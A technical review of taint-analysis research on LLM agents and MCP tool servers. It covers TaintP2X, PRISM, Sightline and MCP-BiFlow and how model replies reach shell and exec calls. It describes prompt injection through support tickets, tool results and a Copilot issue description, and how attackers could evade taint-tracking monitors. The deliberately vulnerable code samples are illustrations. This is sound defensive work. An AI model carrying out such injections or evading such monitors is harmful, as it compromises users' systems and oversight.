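Fuzzing needs an agent that runs, with its services, keys and databases in place. TaintP2X needs only the source code, and unlike LLMSmith it follows the data. He and colleagues built it on Pysa, an open-source taint analyser for Python. The program below has one wrapper, `ask`, and three functions that a user can trigger:

```python
def ask(question):
    return client.complete(question)

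def run_in_shell(command):
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)

def summarise(request):
    print(ask("Summarise this: " + request))

def count_lines(request):
    path = ask("Which file does this mean? " + request)
    run_in_shell("wc -l " + path)

def list_folder():
    run_in_shell("ls")
```

TaintP2X first parses the code and looks for calls to the 97 listed interfaces, including calls made through import aliases. Suppose `client.complete` is on the list. The tool extracts the function or class around the call, here `ask`, and the code it depends on. It then uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the experiments, to classify whether the function acts as a source. TaintP2X reads the result from the model's fixed-format output and adds `ask` to its sources.

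The sinks are 236 functions in five categories, including those that run commands or code, open files, query databases and send network requests. TaintP2X works out the data flow inside each function and then extends it across calls in both directions. Going forward from the sources, it collects the functions that model output can reach. Going backward from the sinks, it collects the functions that can influence a dangerous operation. Only functions in both sets can lie on a complete path:

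| Function | Model output reaches it | It can influence the shell command |
|---|---|---|
| `ask` | Yes | No |
| `summarise` | Yes | No |
| `count_lines` | Yes | Yes |
| `run_in_shell` | Yes | Yes |
| `list_folder` | No | Yes |

The intersection narrows the search to `count_lines` and `run_in_shell`. A function could call both `ask` and `run_in_shell` without passing anything from one to the other, so TaintP2X also checks for an unbroken data flow from source to sink. In `count_lines`, the model's reply becomes `path`, and `path` becomes part of the command, so the tool keeps this candidate.

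Two filters then try to remove false alarms. The controllability filter reconstructs the prompt of each model call from local variables, function arguments and global settings. If the prompt contains only fixed strings and constants, TaintP2X discards the report, on the reasoning that no outsider can influence the reply. The prompt in `count_lines` contains `request`, so this filter keeps the report. The second filter uses a language model to judge whether a check along the path makes the data safe.

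### Tests on known flaws

He and colleagues first tested TaintP2X on 35 documented vulnerabilities. They took 17 from the LLMSmith and AgentFuzz papers and the rest from bug-bounty platforms and vulnerability databases. TaintP2X found 27 of the 35, a recall of 77%, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7.

Those totals count a vulnerability as missed even when a tool couldn't analyse the program or didn't cover that type of flaw. This was the case for 13 of the 35 with LLMSmith and 23 with AgentFuzz, mostly in libraries such as LangChain. Leaving these cases out changes the comparison:

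| Set of known vulnerabilities | Found by TaintP2X | Found by the other tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 35, against LLMSmith | 27 | 17 |
| The 22 that LLMSmith could analyse | 18 | 17 |
| All 35, against AgentFuzz | 27 | 7 |
| The 12 that AgentFuzz could analyse | 10 | 7 |

LLMSmith and TaintP2X have almost the same recall on code injection, the only type of vulnerability that LLMSmith covers. Most of TaintP2X's overall advantage in recall comes from its wider range of sinks. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, where following the data should help most. AgentFuzz also found two vulnerabilities that TaintP2X missed, so a team that can run its agent has a reason to use both methods.

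### Tests on public repositories

For a larger test, the researchers collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model client and a sensitive function, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 taint paths in 75 of them. Of these, 74 ended in functions that run code or commands and 15 in file operations. Fifty of the 74 led to `exec` or `eval`, which run Python code inside the agent, and only 22 led to functions that start another program, such as a shell.

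The researchers submitted 40 issues to the projects' developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five of those. The seven confirmed issues are the best-supported findings, but the other 33 weren't necessarily wrong, since a maintainer may not reply. The researchers did not submit other findings, for example because the vulnerability was already known, had little impact or was in test code.

They also switched parts of the system on and off to measure what each contributes. The precision figures here follow from their counts:

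| Stages in use | Reports | Correct | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Propagation from the listed sources | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| The same, with wrapper discovery | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
| The same, with model review of each path | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
| Full system, with the controllability filter | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

Wrapper discovery increased the number of correct reports by 16, a fifth more than with propagation alone, and left precision unchanged. Review by a language model removed 121 false alarms but also 10 correct reports. The controllability filter removed another 18 reports, seven of them correct.

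Together, the two filters discarded 17 of the 95 correct reports. He et al. list only four missed vulnerabilities for the full system, which doesn't match their counts of correct reports. The remaining false alarms included calls to `subprocess.Popen` without a shell, which TaintP2X treated as sinks although the researchers judged them unexploitable.

The units are also inconsistent. In the first two configurations, the reports and non-reports add up to 4,772, the number of repositories, yet the text describes the same figures as paths or call chains. The full system's 78 correct reports match neither the 101 paths nor the 75 repositories in the abstract. The 68.4% precision is therefore useful for comparing the stages, but it may not mean that 68.4% of the 101 published paths are real vulnerabilities.

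### Does a fixed prompt make the output safe?

The controllability filter treats a reply to a fixed prompt as free from outside influence, which is reasonable if the prompt is the model's only input. If a program sends only a request for "a typical log file name", an attacker has no obvious way to influence the reply. The model can still mistakenly produce a file name that breaks the command, so the developer should avoid the shell anyway.

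Many agents read more than their prompt. Both functions below use the same fixed question, and both give the model a support ticket that a stranger may have written:

```python
PROMPT = "Which log file does the newest support ticket mention?"

def count_with_joined_text():
    ticket = read_newest_ticket()
    path = client.complete(PROMPT + ticket)
    subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)

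def count_with_tool():
    path = agent.run(PROMPT, tools=[read_newest_ticket])
    subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
```

In `count_with_joined_text`, the program adds the ticket to the prompt before it calls the model. He et al. define a controllable prompt as one derived from user inputs, function parameters or other dynamic sources. The ticket is a dynamic source, so the filter should keep the report. Their introduction describes a narrower rule that accepts only user-controlled inputs, such as web inputs and function parameters. An implementer who read those examples as a complete list would discard the report, because the ticket is neither.

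In `count_with_tool`, `agent.run` stands for a framework function that lets the model call tools before it answers. The only prompt in the developer's code is a constant, and the ticket enters later, when the model calls the tool. Applied literally, the rule discards the report, although anyone who can file a ticket can influence the command. This would be a missed vulnerability under the *TaintP2X* threat model, which explicitly includes attackers who plant text in files and retrieved documents.

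According to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026), GitHub's Copilot automatically received an issue's description as a prompt when a developer opened a coding environment from that issue. An attacker could obtain an access token by hiding instructions in the description, without typing anything into the victim's assistant. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

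An agent can also store text and use it later. In the vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed in the manual review, the agent stored part of a user's message, which reached the sink only during a second interaction in the same session. A filter that examined only the prompt of the later model call could overlook the stored text.

A safer rule would discard a report only if everything the model reads before replying is constant, including tool descriptions, tool results, retrieved documents and saved conversations. Few useful agents would meet that condition, so for most audits it makes more sense to use controllability only to decide which reports to read first, not to delete any. The filter's results support this, since it removed seven correct reports along with 11 false alarms.

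### Support in general-purpose analysers

GitHub's additions to CodeQL for language models mainly track data going into the model rather than its output. GitHub's *System prompt injection* documents a query for JavaScript and TypeScript that reports user-controlled data in a system prompt or a tool description. The query treats the prompt as the sink and does not track the model's reply. It is in the default code-scanning suite. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announced the query in July, together with new prompt sinks for the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google libraries. For Python, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 (2026-02-05)* (2026) introduced an experimental prompt-injection query.

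A clean result from the JavaScript query doesn't mean the model's output is safe to run. One fix GitHub recommends is to move the user's text out of the system prompt and into a message with the "user" role. This keeps the text out of the developer's instructions, but the model still reads it, so the text can still influence a file name that the program later passes to a shell.

The changes that GitHub (2026) announced for CodeQL 2.26.4 in September include no source for model output. They do add taint tracking through Python's `list.extend` and `list.insert`, which agents often use to build argument vectors.

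A team can add the missing source in CodeQL or Semgrep, and a basic rule needs little more than a list of model calls. GitHub's prompt sinks are a good starting point for JavaScript, because a function that takes a prompt usually returns the reply. In both tools, the list also has to include the team's own wrappers and the points where a framework or tool server passes the model's arguments to a function.

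Amazon's code scanner has a built-in Python detector, described in AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025), that flags model-generated content a program processes or displays without enough validation. GitHub now uses a language model to review code in some languages that CodeQL doesn't cover, including shell scripts. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), the findings are advisory and cannot block a merge, so a team that wants to enforce a rule about model output in those files needs a separate check.

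## Following data through the model call itself

An analyser that marks every model reply as a source can't distinguish replies an outsider could have influenced from those no outsider could have. It needs a data-flow summary of the model call to do that.

A person can write a summary of Python's `strip` by reading its code, but not of a model call, because the reply depends on billions of numerical weights. As with any function that lacks a summary, the analyser must assume either that no input reaches the output, which misses every flow through the model, or that every input does, which adds flows that never happen.

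These spurious flows accumulate in systems that label data while an agent runs. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), such systems can currently only give a model's output the labels of all its inputs. The agent then puts that output into its next prompt. Once it has read one untrusted web page, everything it writes carries the page's label, even replies that have nothing to do with the page. This is called label creep, or "label explosion" in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), which points out that labels lose their purpose once every piece of data carries all of them.

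### When an input reaches the output

Programs usually build prompts from templates with slots, or placeholders, which they fill at run time. This version of the line-counting tool has three:

```python
def count_lines(request, tone):
    prompt = f"""{tone}
Files in this folder: {list_files()}
Which file does this request mean? {request}
Reply with the file name only."""
    path = client.complete(prompt)
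    subprocess.run("wc -l " + path, shell=True)
```

*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng et al., 2026) introduced the idea of reach for a single placeholder, and *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) adopted it with a fuller definition. A placeholder reaches the output if its content appears there, whether copied, reworded, translated or summarised, or if it determined something about the reply, such as a choice, a number, the format or the length.

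Suppose the folder holds `notes.txt` and `todo.txt`, the user asks how many tasks are left, and the model replies `todo.txt`:

| Placeholder | Content | Does it reach the output? |
|---|---|---|
| `tone` | A request to be friendly | No, the reply shows no trace of it |
| `list_files()` | The two file names | Yes, the model copied one of them |
| `request` | The question about tasks | Yes, it determined which name the model chose |

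The request counts even though the reply repeats none of its words, so reach is broader than the explicit flows that most taint analysers track. This breadth suits agents, where the same text can be data at one moment and an instruction at the next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that a guarantee covering only explicit flows is weakest in this situation.

If o is the output and p₁, ..., pₙ are the placeholders, the taint rule for a model call is:

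tainted(o) if and only if, for some i, reach(pᵢ) and tainted(pᵢ)

`path` is tainted if a stranger can write only the request, but under the rule it counts as clean if the stranger can write only the tone setting.

### PRISM: labelling what the model did

PRISM, a method by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, determines which inputs reach a model's output by comparing the output with the inputs. An agent finds the model calls in a program, infers a plausible value for each placeholder in their prompts from the surrounding code, and runs the completed prompts. People or language models then choose from 25 labels to describe what happened to each placeholder.

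The labels vary along two dimensions. One is how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The exact words | The reply repeats a file name |
| L3 | The meaning, in other words | The model rewords a bug report |
| L2 | The main points | The model shortens a long document to two sentences |
| L1 | A single signal | The model turns a product review into a score of 4 |
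| L0 | Nothing visible | The tone setting leaves no trace |

The other dimension is the form of the output the program receives, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or something executable, such as code or a shell command. A file name in prose is usually harmless, but the same name in a generated command may cause a program to open the file.

Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions and added ten after reviewing 200 examples. A placeholder can have several labels, and about three quarters did in the full collection of 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

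PRISM treats a placeholder as not reaching the output only if all its labels are among the following four. "Ignored" means the placeholder had no observable effect, "Missing Context" and "Missing Capabilities" mean the model lacked the information or the tools to use it, and "Policy Refusal" means the model declined. PRISM counts doubtful cases as reaching the output, including those where the output relies mostly on the model's general knowledge.

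Xu, Cheng and colleagues call the method sound relative to its labelling. PRISM drops a true flow only if the labellers give nothing but non-reaching labels to a placeholder that does reach the output. This follows directly from the rule, so the practical question is how often the labellers are wrong.

Three models from different companies labelled all the pairs, discussed their disagreements for up to three rounds, and settled the rest by majority vote. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.72 on a sample of 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled. Agreement makes careless labelling less likely, but the labellers could still share an error.

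In only 7.0% of the pairs was every label non-reaching. Assuming that every input reaches the output is therefore right about 93% of the time, by PRISM's own labels, which leaves little for PRISM to rule out. The researchers also used PRISM to remove irrelevant code from program slices, which are the lines that can affect a given point in a program. It removed an average of 1.1% of lines across 295 files, and in 263 of those files there was nothing to remove.

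### The test on 353 pairs

To test PRISM for taint analysis, Xu, Cheng and colleagues used 353 pairs, each a placeholder and a dangerous sink, from 62 Python files. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could get content into that sink through the model's reply. They answered yes for 110 pairs and no for 243.

PRISM makes this decision in two steps. It rejects a pair if the placeholder has only non-reaching labels. For every other pair, a language model reads the source code and judges whether the reply can travel to the sink. The researchers compared this with assuming that everything flows and with asking a language model the whole question directly. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are:

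| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assume that everything flows | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Direct question, best of four models (DeepSeek) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM, weakest of four models (DeepSeek) | 69.7% | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| PRISM, best of four models (GPT-5.5) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

The best run's figures correspond to seven missed flows and 39 false alarms, but the paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each. That would make precision and recall both 84.5%, which doesn't match any run in the results.

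PRISM clearly outperformed the direct question, but the labels may explain only part of the improvement. If the test set resembles the full collection, about 7% of its pairs, or 25, had only non-reaching labels. The best run rejected 211 pairs, so most of the rejections would have come from the second step, in which a model reads the code without also having to judge what another model did with the prompt. Because the researchers didn't test that step alone, the results don't show how much the labels add.

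The labels are also useful for deciding which reports to read first. The reviewers found a flow to the sink in 52 of 61 pairs where the model had turned a placeholder into program code, and in 7 of 8 where it had produced shell commands. They found one in 4 of 26 pairs where the model had reduced the placeholder to a category, and in none of the 11 where it had written a general summary.

### Six flaws in OpenClaw

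Xu, Cheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant written in TypeScript. They took six flaws that they could still reproduce with two commercial models and compared the code before and after each fix, which gave twelve pairs. PRISM classified all twelve correctly, while the direct question produced one false alarm and two misses.

Twelve pairs is a very small sample. A method that is right 80% of the time would still get all twelve right in about 7% of such tests, and these pairs cover only six flaws, each seen twice. The researchers had also reproduced each attack beforehand. Using labels that describe a known attack's output to tell whether it worked is easier than predicting an unknown attack.

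In CVE-2026-22175, one of the six, an outsider's message enters OpenClaw's prompt, and OpenClaw has a function that starts other programs. The message reaches that function only if the model turns it into a tool call, and whether the model will do so can't be determined from OpenClaw's code.

The same case raises a doubt about the test. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw let attackers bypass the restrictions on commands that a user had permanently approved. GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026) describes a fix in the code that recognises and stores these approvals. That code handles commands after the model has written them. Yet Xu, Cheng and colleagues report that the fix made the model refuse, which changed the label to "Policy Refusal". It's hard to see how a change to the approval code would make the model refuse.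 If the refusal had another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs, PRISM's answer was correct but didn't depend on the fix.

### Attention as the route between positions

Labelling each call with other models is slow. Xu, Li and colleagues, whose team shares two members with the PRISM project, found that it takes about 10,400 tokens, 13 seconds and four US cents for each placeholder and labeller. Their tool, Sightline, takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call because it measures activity inside a model instead.

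Sightline relies on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vectors pass through a series of layers, where most operations change each vector separately and only attention moves information between positions.

Each layer contains several attention heads. At a given position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and each earlier one. The comparison gives each of these positions an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the positions' value vectors, and the layer adds the result to the vector at the current position.

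Xu, Li and colleagues prove a limit on how much one position can affect a later one through a single head:

```text
‖∂o_t / ∂ĥ_s‖  ≤  a_ts · c_ts

c_ts = ‖W_O‖ · ( ‖W_V‖ + ‖v_s − ō_t‖ · ‖q_t‖ · ‖W_K‖ / √d )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s, t | An earlier position, for example inside a placeholder, and a later one |
| ĥ_s | The vector at s, rescaled, as the head receives it |
| o_t | The head's output at t |
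| ∂o_t / ∂ĥ_s | How o_t responds to a very small change in ĥ_s |
| a_ts | The share of attention that the head at t gives to s |
| q_t, v_s | The query at t and the value at s |
| ō_t | The weighted average of the values |
| W_K, W_V, W_O | The matrices that produce the keys, the values and the head's output |
| d | The number of entries in a query or key |
| ‖ ‖ | The length of a vector, or the most by which a matrix can stretch one |

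A change at s can affect the head's output in only two ways. It can change the value that s contributes, which gives the `‖W_V‖` term. It can also change the key at s and so redistribute the attention, which gives the longer term. Both effects are proportional to a_ts. If a head gives s 1% of its attention and c_ts is 20, a tiny change at s moves the output by at most 0.2 times the size of the change.

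The researchers extend this limit through all the layers of a transformer. If no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, a very small change in the placeholder does not affect the output. They checked this and their other theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

The theorem alone rarely rules out a placeholder's influence, because ordinary attention gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight. It also doesn't fully cover hybrid models, which have other layers that mix information across positions.

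### Reading without using

A large share of attention on a placeholder doesn't prove that the model used it. An attention head can read a position and then multiply its value by a matrix that turns it into zero, or another head can cancel the contribution. In one real call from the study, the model read both a query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of a prompt), but only the query affected the answer.

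A tiny share of attention doesn't prove that a placeholder had no effect on the output, either. A placeholder's content helps to set its own key, so different content can attract much more attention. Xu, Li and colleagues construct a head that gives a placeholder about two billionths of its attention, even though changing the placeholder would reverse the output. They found nothing this extreme in real calls. In Qwen3-8B, at least 11 of the 1,152 heads gave each true flow 1% or more of their attention.

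Sightline therefore uses examples to learn which reads matter. For each head, it records the output's average and peak attention to the placeholder, and the placeholder's share of the output's attention to the whole prompt. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines them into one score. Its weights can be negative, so high attention from certain heads can count as evidence that the language model did not use the placeholder.

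Three language models following the PRISM procedure produced the labels for training and testing, so Sightline's results depend on those models' judgement. In a separate check that did not rely on that judgement, the researchers planted unique names, numbers and web addresses in placeholders and kept the 476 cases in which the output repeated them exactly. Sightline reported all 476 flows.

### Why gradients fade when the model is confident

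Another approach measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information a span of the prompt passes to the output when small disturbances alter the span's numerical representation. In the paper's example, an applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction and 27 to the employer's criteria. The paper also proves that the estimate doesn't understate the flow, but only for very small disturbances around one fixed prompt.

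This kind of signal fades when the model is nearly certain of its answer. Xu, Li and colleagues show that the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, obeys this limit:

```text
‖gradient of log p‖  ≤  √2 · (1 − p) · ‖J‖
```

Here p is the probability the model gives the token it produced, and J describes how small changes in the placeholder affect the model's raw scores for each token. At p = 0.999, the factor 1 − p is only 0.001. A placeholder may be the reason p is so high, but a slight change to it barely changes p. In the line-counting tool, the request about tasks could make `todo.txt` almost inevitable and still have a gradient near zero.

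Such confidence is common. For one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. On the most confident fifth of outputs, guessing would rank a true flow above a placeholder that didn't reach the output 50% of the time. GIF did so 62.5% to 75.3% of the time, depending on the model, and Sightline did so 90.9% to 96.0% of the time.

Deleting a placeholder and measuring the change avoids part of this problem but fails if the same content appears elsewhere in the prompt. With two extra copies, that method ranked pairs correctly 54.0% to 68.8% of the time, while Sightline did so at least 99% of the time.

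Xu, Li and colleagues implemented the competing methods themselves and chose these cases because their theory predicted the failures. GIF did better when its developers, Štorek and colleagues, tested it on samples from three benchmarks of prompt injection and data leaks. They report ranking scores between 80% and 91% on the same scale. The task in those tests was to detect whether an agent's whole run had broken a rule, which differs from deciding what to do with each placeholder.

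### How calibration bounds the miss rate

A score needs a threshold below which Sightline prunes a placeholder, meaning that it treats the placeholder as not reaching the output. Xu, Li and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any score:

1. Collect labelled calls from many repository families. A family is a repository together with its copies.
2. From each family, pick one call at random that contains a true flow, then one true flow from that call.
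3. Choose a target miss rate α, such as 1%. With n families, let k be α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Sort the scores and use the k-th lowest as the threshold.

With 1,000 families and a 1% target, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new family resembles the others, the score of a true flow drawn from it in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Sightline misses the flow only if that score is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of at most 10 in 1,001, just under 1%.

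At this target, Sightline pruned between 43.9% and 65.6% of the spurious flows on four small open models:

| Model | Pruned by Sightline | Pruned by the best competing method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B (hybrid) | 43.9% | 26.8% |

The measured miss rate was about 1%, as intended. It stayed near 1% when the researchers calibrated Sightline on one collection of repositories and tested it on another, although Sightline then pruned slightly less.

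The percentages apply only to the placeholders that failed to reach the output, which were 12% to 14% of the total, so Sightline removed roughly five to nine of every hundred labels. The same pruning could matter more in an agent, where labels accumulate from step to step. The researchers tested this with a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, using a looser target of 5%, and Sightline removed half of the label creep. A simulated runtime policy that blocks actions with side effects if they carry an untrusted label stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%.

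Many agents use commercial models whose attention can't be inspected. Sightline can instead feed the recorded prompt and reply to an open model and measure attention there. This worked about as well as measuring attention in the original model. However, the "closed" models in the experiment were the same four small ones, with their reasoning mode switched off. A commercial model may write hidden reasoning before it answers, and a substitute given only the prompt and the reply would miss any influence that passed through that reasoning.

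### An attacker who chooses the input

The 1% limit is an average over calls like those used for calibration and over calibration sets, so the threshold from one set can give a miss rate above 1%. Xu, Li and colleagues offer a stricter threshold that keeps the miss rate within the limit for at least 90% of calibration sets. With this threshold, Sightline pruned 33.7% to 58.0% of the spurious flows.

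The miss rate for some groups of outputs can also be well above the average. In an analysis calibrated to miss 5% of true flows overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of those in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth fixes this particular problem, but only because the researchers knew which groups to separate.

The proof assumes that new families are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. An attacker who writes text specifically to influence the model while keeping Sightline's score low violates this assumption, and the theorem then gives no limit. The researchers report no experiment with such an attacker. The attack calls that their simulated policy stopped came from an existing benchmark, whose attacks were not designed to defeat Sightline.

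Even an unskilled attacker can evade taint tracking by repeating an attack. If each successful attack had an independent 1% chance of losing its taint label, an attacker with 100 successes would have a 63% chance of at least one miss. A 1% miss rate may be acceptable for finding bugs in ordinary software, but a security boundary has to withstand repeated attacks.

A safer design removes the doubtful input before the model writes its final reply. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2025) worked on assigning labels only from inputs that influence a reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes their method as finding the messages that influenced the reply, then generating the reply again from those messages alone. A message left out of the second call cannot directly influence the new reply, even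 if the method misjudged its influence on the first, but it may still have affected which other messages were kept. In more than 85% of cases, the approach gave less restrictive labels than asking the model to predict them, but it needs at least one more model call.

### Recorded calls and code that has not run

Sightline analyses a recorded call, with its actual prompt and reply, so it can be used to monitor an agent or review old logs. An auditor who examines code before release has no such record and needs to know whether any value of a placeholder could influence the reply in any run.

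One recorded run can prove that a placeholder can reach the output, but it can't rule it out. In the recorded run of the line-counting tool, the tone setting contained a request to be friendly and had no effect. If customers can edit that setting, one of them could replace the request with an instruction about which file to name. The model might follow it, and the shell would then receive that customer's choice of file in `path`.

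This gap affects PRISM when Xu, Cheng and colleagues use it for taint analysis. Its labels describe one run with an ordinary, invented value, while the reviewers in the 353-pair test considered an attacker with full control. The reviewers found that four of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored" did allow a flow to the sink. Some of the four may also have had a reaching label, in which case PRISM would have kept them.

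Xu, Li and colleagues checked how much the choice of value matters by having other models invent new values for 100 placeholders. For 96% to 98% of the placeholders, the new values did not change whether the placeholder reached the output. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but none of the new values came from someone trying to change the result.

An auditor looking for command injection should therefore assume that anything an outsider can write into a placeholder reaches the reply. The auditor can still use PRISM's labels to rank the most dangerous reports first, and recorded runs to confirm suspected flows.

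## Finding the path through agent frameworks and tool servers

An analyser can have the right sources and sinks and still miss a flow, because it follows only the calls in its call graph. Many calls in agents and tool servers are hidden from it. A developer writes a function and registers it as a tool, and often nothing in the developer's code calls it. When the model requests the tool by name, a library looks up the name and calls the function.

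### A small server where the trail breaks

The server below offers two tools. The line `@tool` is a decorator. It passes the function beneath it to `tool`, which stores it in a table under that function's name. `subprocess.getoutput` runs a string in a shell and returns the output.

```text
 1  TOOLS = {}
 2
 3  def tool(function):
 4      TOOLS[function.__name__] = function
 5      return function
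 6
 7  @tool
 8  def count_lines(arguments):
 9      path = arguments["path"]
10      return subprocess.getoutput("wc -l " + path)
11
12  @tool
13  def list_folder(arguments):
14      return subprocess.getoutput("ls")
15
16  def handle_call(request):
17      handler = TOOLS[request["name"]]
18      return handler(request["arguments"])
```

The source is `request["arguments"]`, which the model wrote, and the sink is the command string on line 10. Line 18 connects them, but the function it calls depends on a name that arrives at run time. If the analyser doesn't track the contents of `TOOLS`, its call graph has no target for that call. Taint then stops at line 18 and the analyser reports nothing. In a real server the path is often even harder to trace, because `tool` and `handle_call` belong to a library whose code the analyser may not read.

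Two rules that describe the dispatch close the gap:

1. `@tool` publishes the function beneath it under the function's own name.
2. `handle_call` passes `request["arguments"]` to the function published under `request["name"]`.

The analyser can now add an edge from line 18 to the parameter of each published function. Taint reaches `arguments` on line 8, then `path`, then the command, and the analyser reports the flow. The analyser also taints the parameter of `list_folder`, but raises no false alarm because that parameter never enters a command.

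### Recovering the entry points

An entry point is a function through which outside input first enters a program's own code. Analysers for web applications find entry points by recognising how popular frameworks declare them. Tool servers are less uniform. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 servers written in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

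| How the server exposes its tools | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript |
|---|---:|---:|
| Declares each tool directly, for example with a decorator | 54 | 30 |
| Registers each tool through a separate function | 1 | 14 |
| Sends every tool call to one general handler | 13 | 44 |
| Other or mixed | 32 | 12 |

*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) identified 56 patterns for declaring or registering tools across seven languages. A taint-analysis model that covers only direct declarations would handle about half of the Python servers and less than a third of those in other languages.

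Hou and colleagues built an analyser, MCP-BiFlow, that recovers the entry points before it tracks any data. It first collects publication facts, which link a tool's name to the place where the server announces the tool and to a candidate function. It then collects dispatch facts, which link the name to the code that runs when a call arrives. MCP-BiFlow recognises ten forms of publication and 16 forms of dispatch. The dispatch forms belong to four families:

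| Family | How the server finds the code to run |
|---|---|
| Protocol | A general handler, registered with the MCP library, receives every tool call |
| Branch | A test such as `if name == "count_lines"` selects the code |
| Registry | The server looks up the name in a table, as in `TOOLS[name]` |
| Reflective | The server builds a function's name from the tool's name and looks it up, as in `getattr(self, "handle_" + name)` |

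MCP-BiFlow then joins the facts that share a tool name. Each resulting entry point records the tool's name, the function that implements it, and the dispatcher branch that leads to that function. If MCP-BiFlow finds no dispatch fact for a tool, it uses the function from the publication fact.

When one function serves several tools, MCP-BiFlow taints the variable that holds the arguments only in the branch that belongs to the tool under analysis. For example, a dispatcher might hold the arguments of every call in one variable and contain the code for both `count_lines` and `list_folder`. Tainting that variable everywhere would mix up the two tools.

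### Flows into operations and back to the model

MCP-BiFlow looks for flows in two directions. A request-side flow runs from the arguments of a tool call to a dangerous operation, as in `count_lines`. MCP-BiFlow treats only the decoded arguments as the source, because other parts of the request, such as the tool's name, just route the call.

A return-side flow goes from outside content to the tool's result, which the model may then read. The sources include web pages, files, logs and the output of other programs, and the sink is the value the tool returns. `count_lines` also has a return-side flow because it returns the output of `wc`. This kind of flow doesn't execute a command, but it can carry a prompt injection to the model or expose private data.

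Many tools exist to return outside content, so a return-side flow isn't necessarily a bug. MCP-BiFlow ignores results that the server composes from fixed text, such as a status message, but it can't determine whether a web page that a tool was built to fetch contains hostile instructions. The flow is more serious when it leads to a request-side flow. In one server for Kubernetes, which runs software in containers, log text returned to the agent could influence a later tool call that ran a command. An analyser can find both halves of this chain in the server's code, but the model that connects them isn't part of that code.

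Like TaintP2X, MCP-BiFlow finds complete paths by searching forward from the sources and backward from the sinks and keeping what both searches reach. It then discards paths that contain an effective check. Fixed rules decide the clear cases. For the others, a language model judges whether a check blocks the flow and whether the requester still controls the value.

### MCP-BiFlow on known and unknown flaws

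Hou and colleagues compared MCP-BiFlow with four other analysers on 32 confirmed flaws in tool servers:

| Analyser | Flaws found | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| MCP-BiFlow | 30 | 94% |
| MCPScan, made for MCP servers | 11 | 34% |
| Snyk Code, a commercial analyser | 10 | 31% |
| Semgrep | 8 | 25% |
| CodeQL | 1 | 3% |

CodeQL ran with its default queries, which do not model MCP tools. Snyk Code recognises some MCP entry points but missed flaws behind less direct dispatch. At least six of the 32 flaws were outside MCPScan's scope, so its figure understates how well it does on the flaws it covers. The test contains only vulnerable cases, so it does not measure false alarms.

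The paper is also inconsistent about which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. According to the text, one is a flaw in a web-fetching server that the paper uses as its worked example. The results table lists that flaw as found and a different one as missed.

The researchers then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 server repositories. It produced 549 groups of similar candidate paths in 424 servers, and manual review confirmed 118 distinct paths in 87 servers. In the first round of review, 122 of 216 rejections were because user input didn't control the target of the request. The final review applied stricter standards because its results went to the developers, so the proportion of candidates that survived doesn't directly measure precision.

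Of the 118 confirmed paths, 88 end in `execAsync` or `execSync`, names that JavaScript programs commonly use for functions that run a command string in a shell. One is in a server for viewing and editing text files. When the requested path is a directory, the server checks only that the path is absolute (starts from the top of the file system) before putting it into a command string. An absolute path can still contain characters that the shell interprets.

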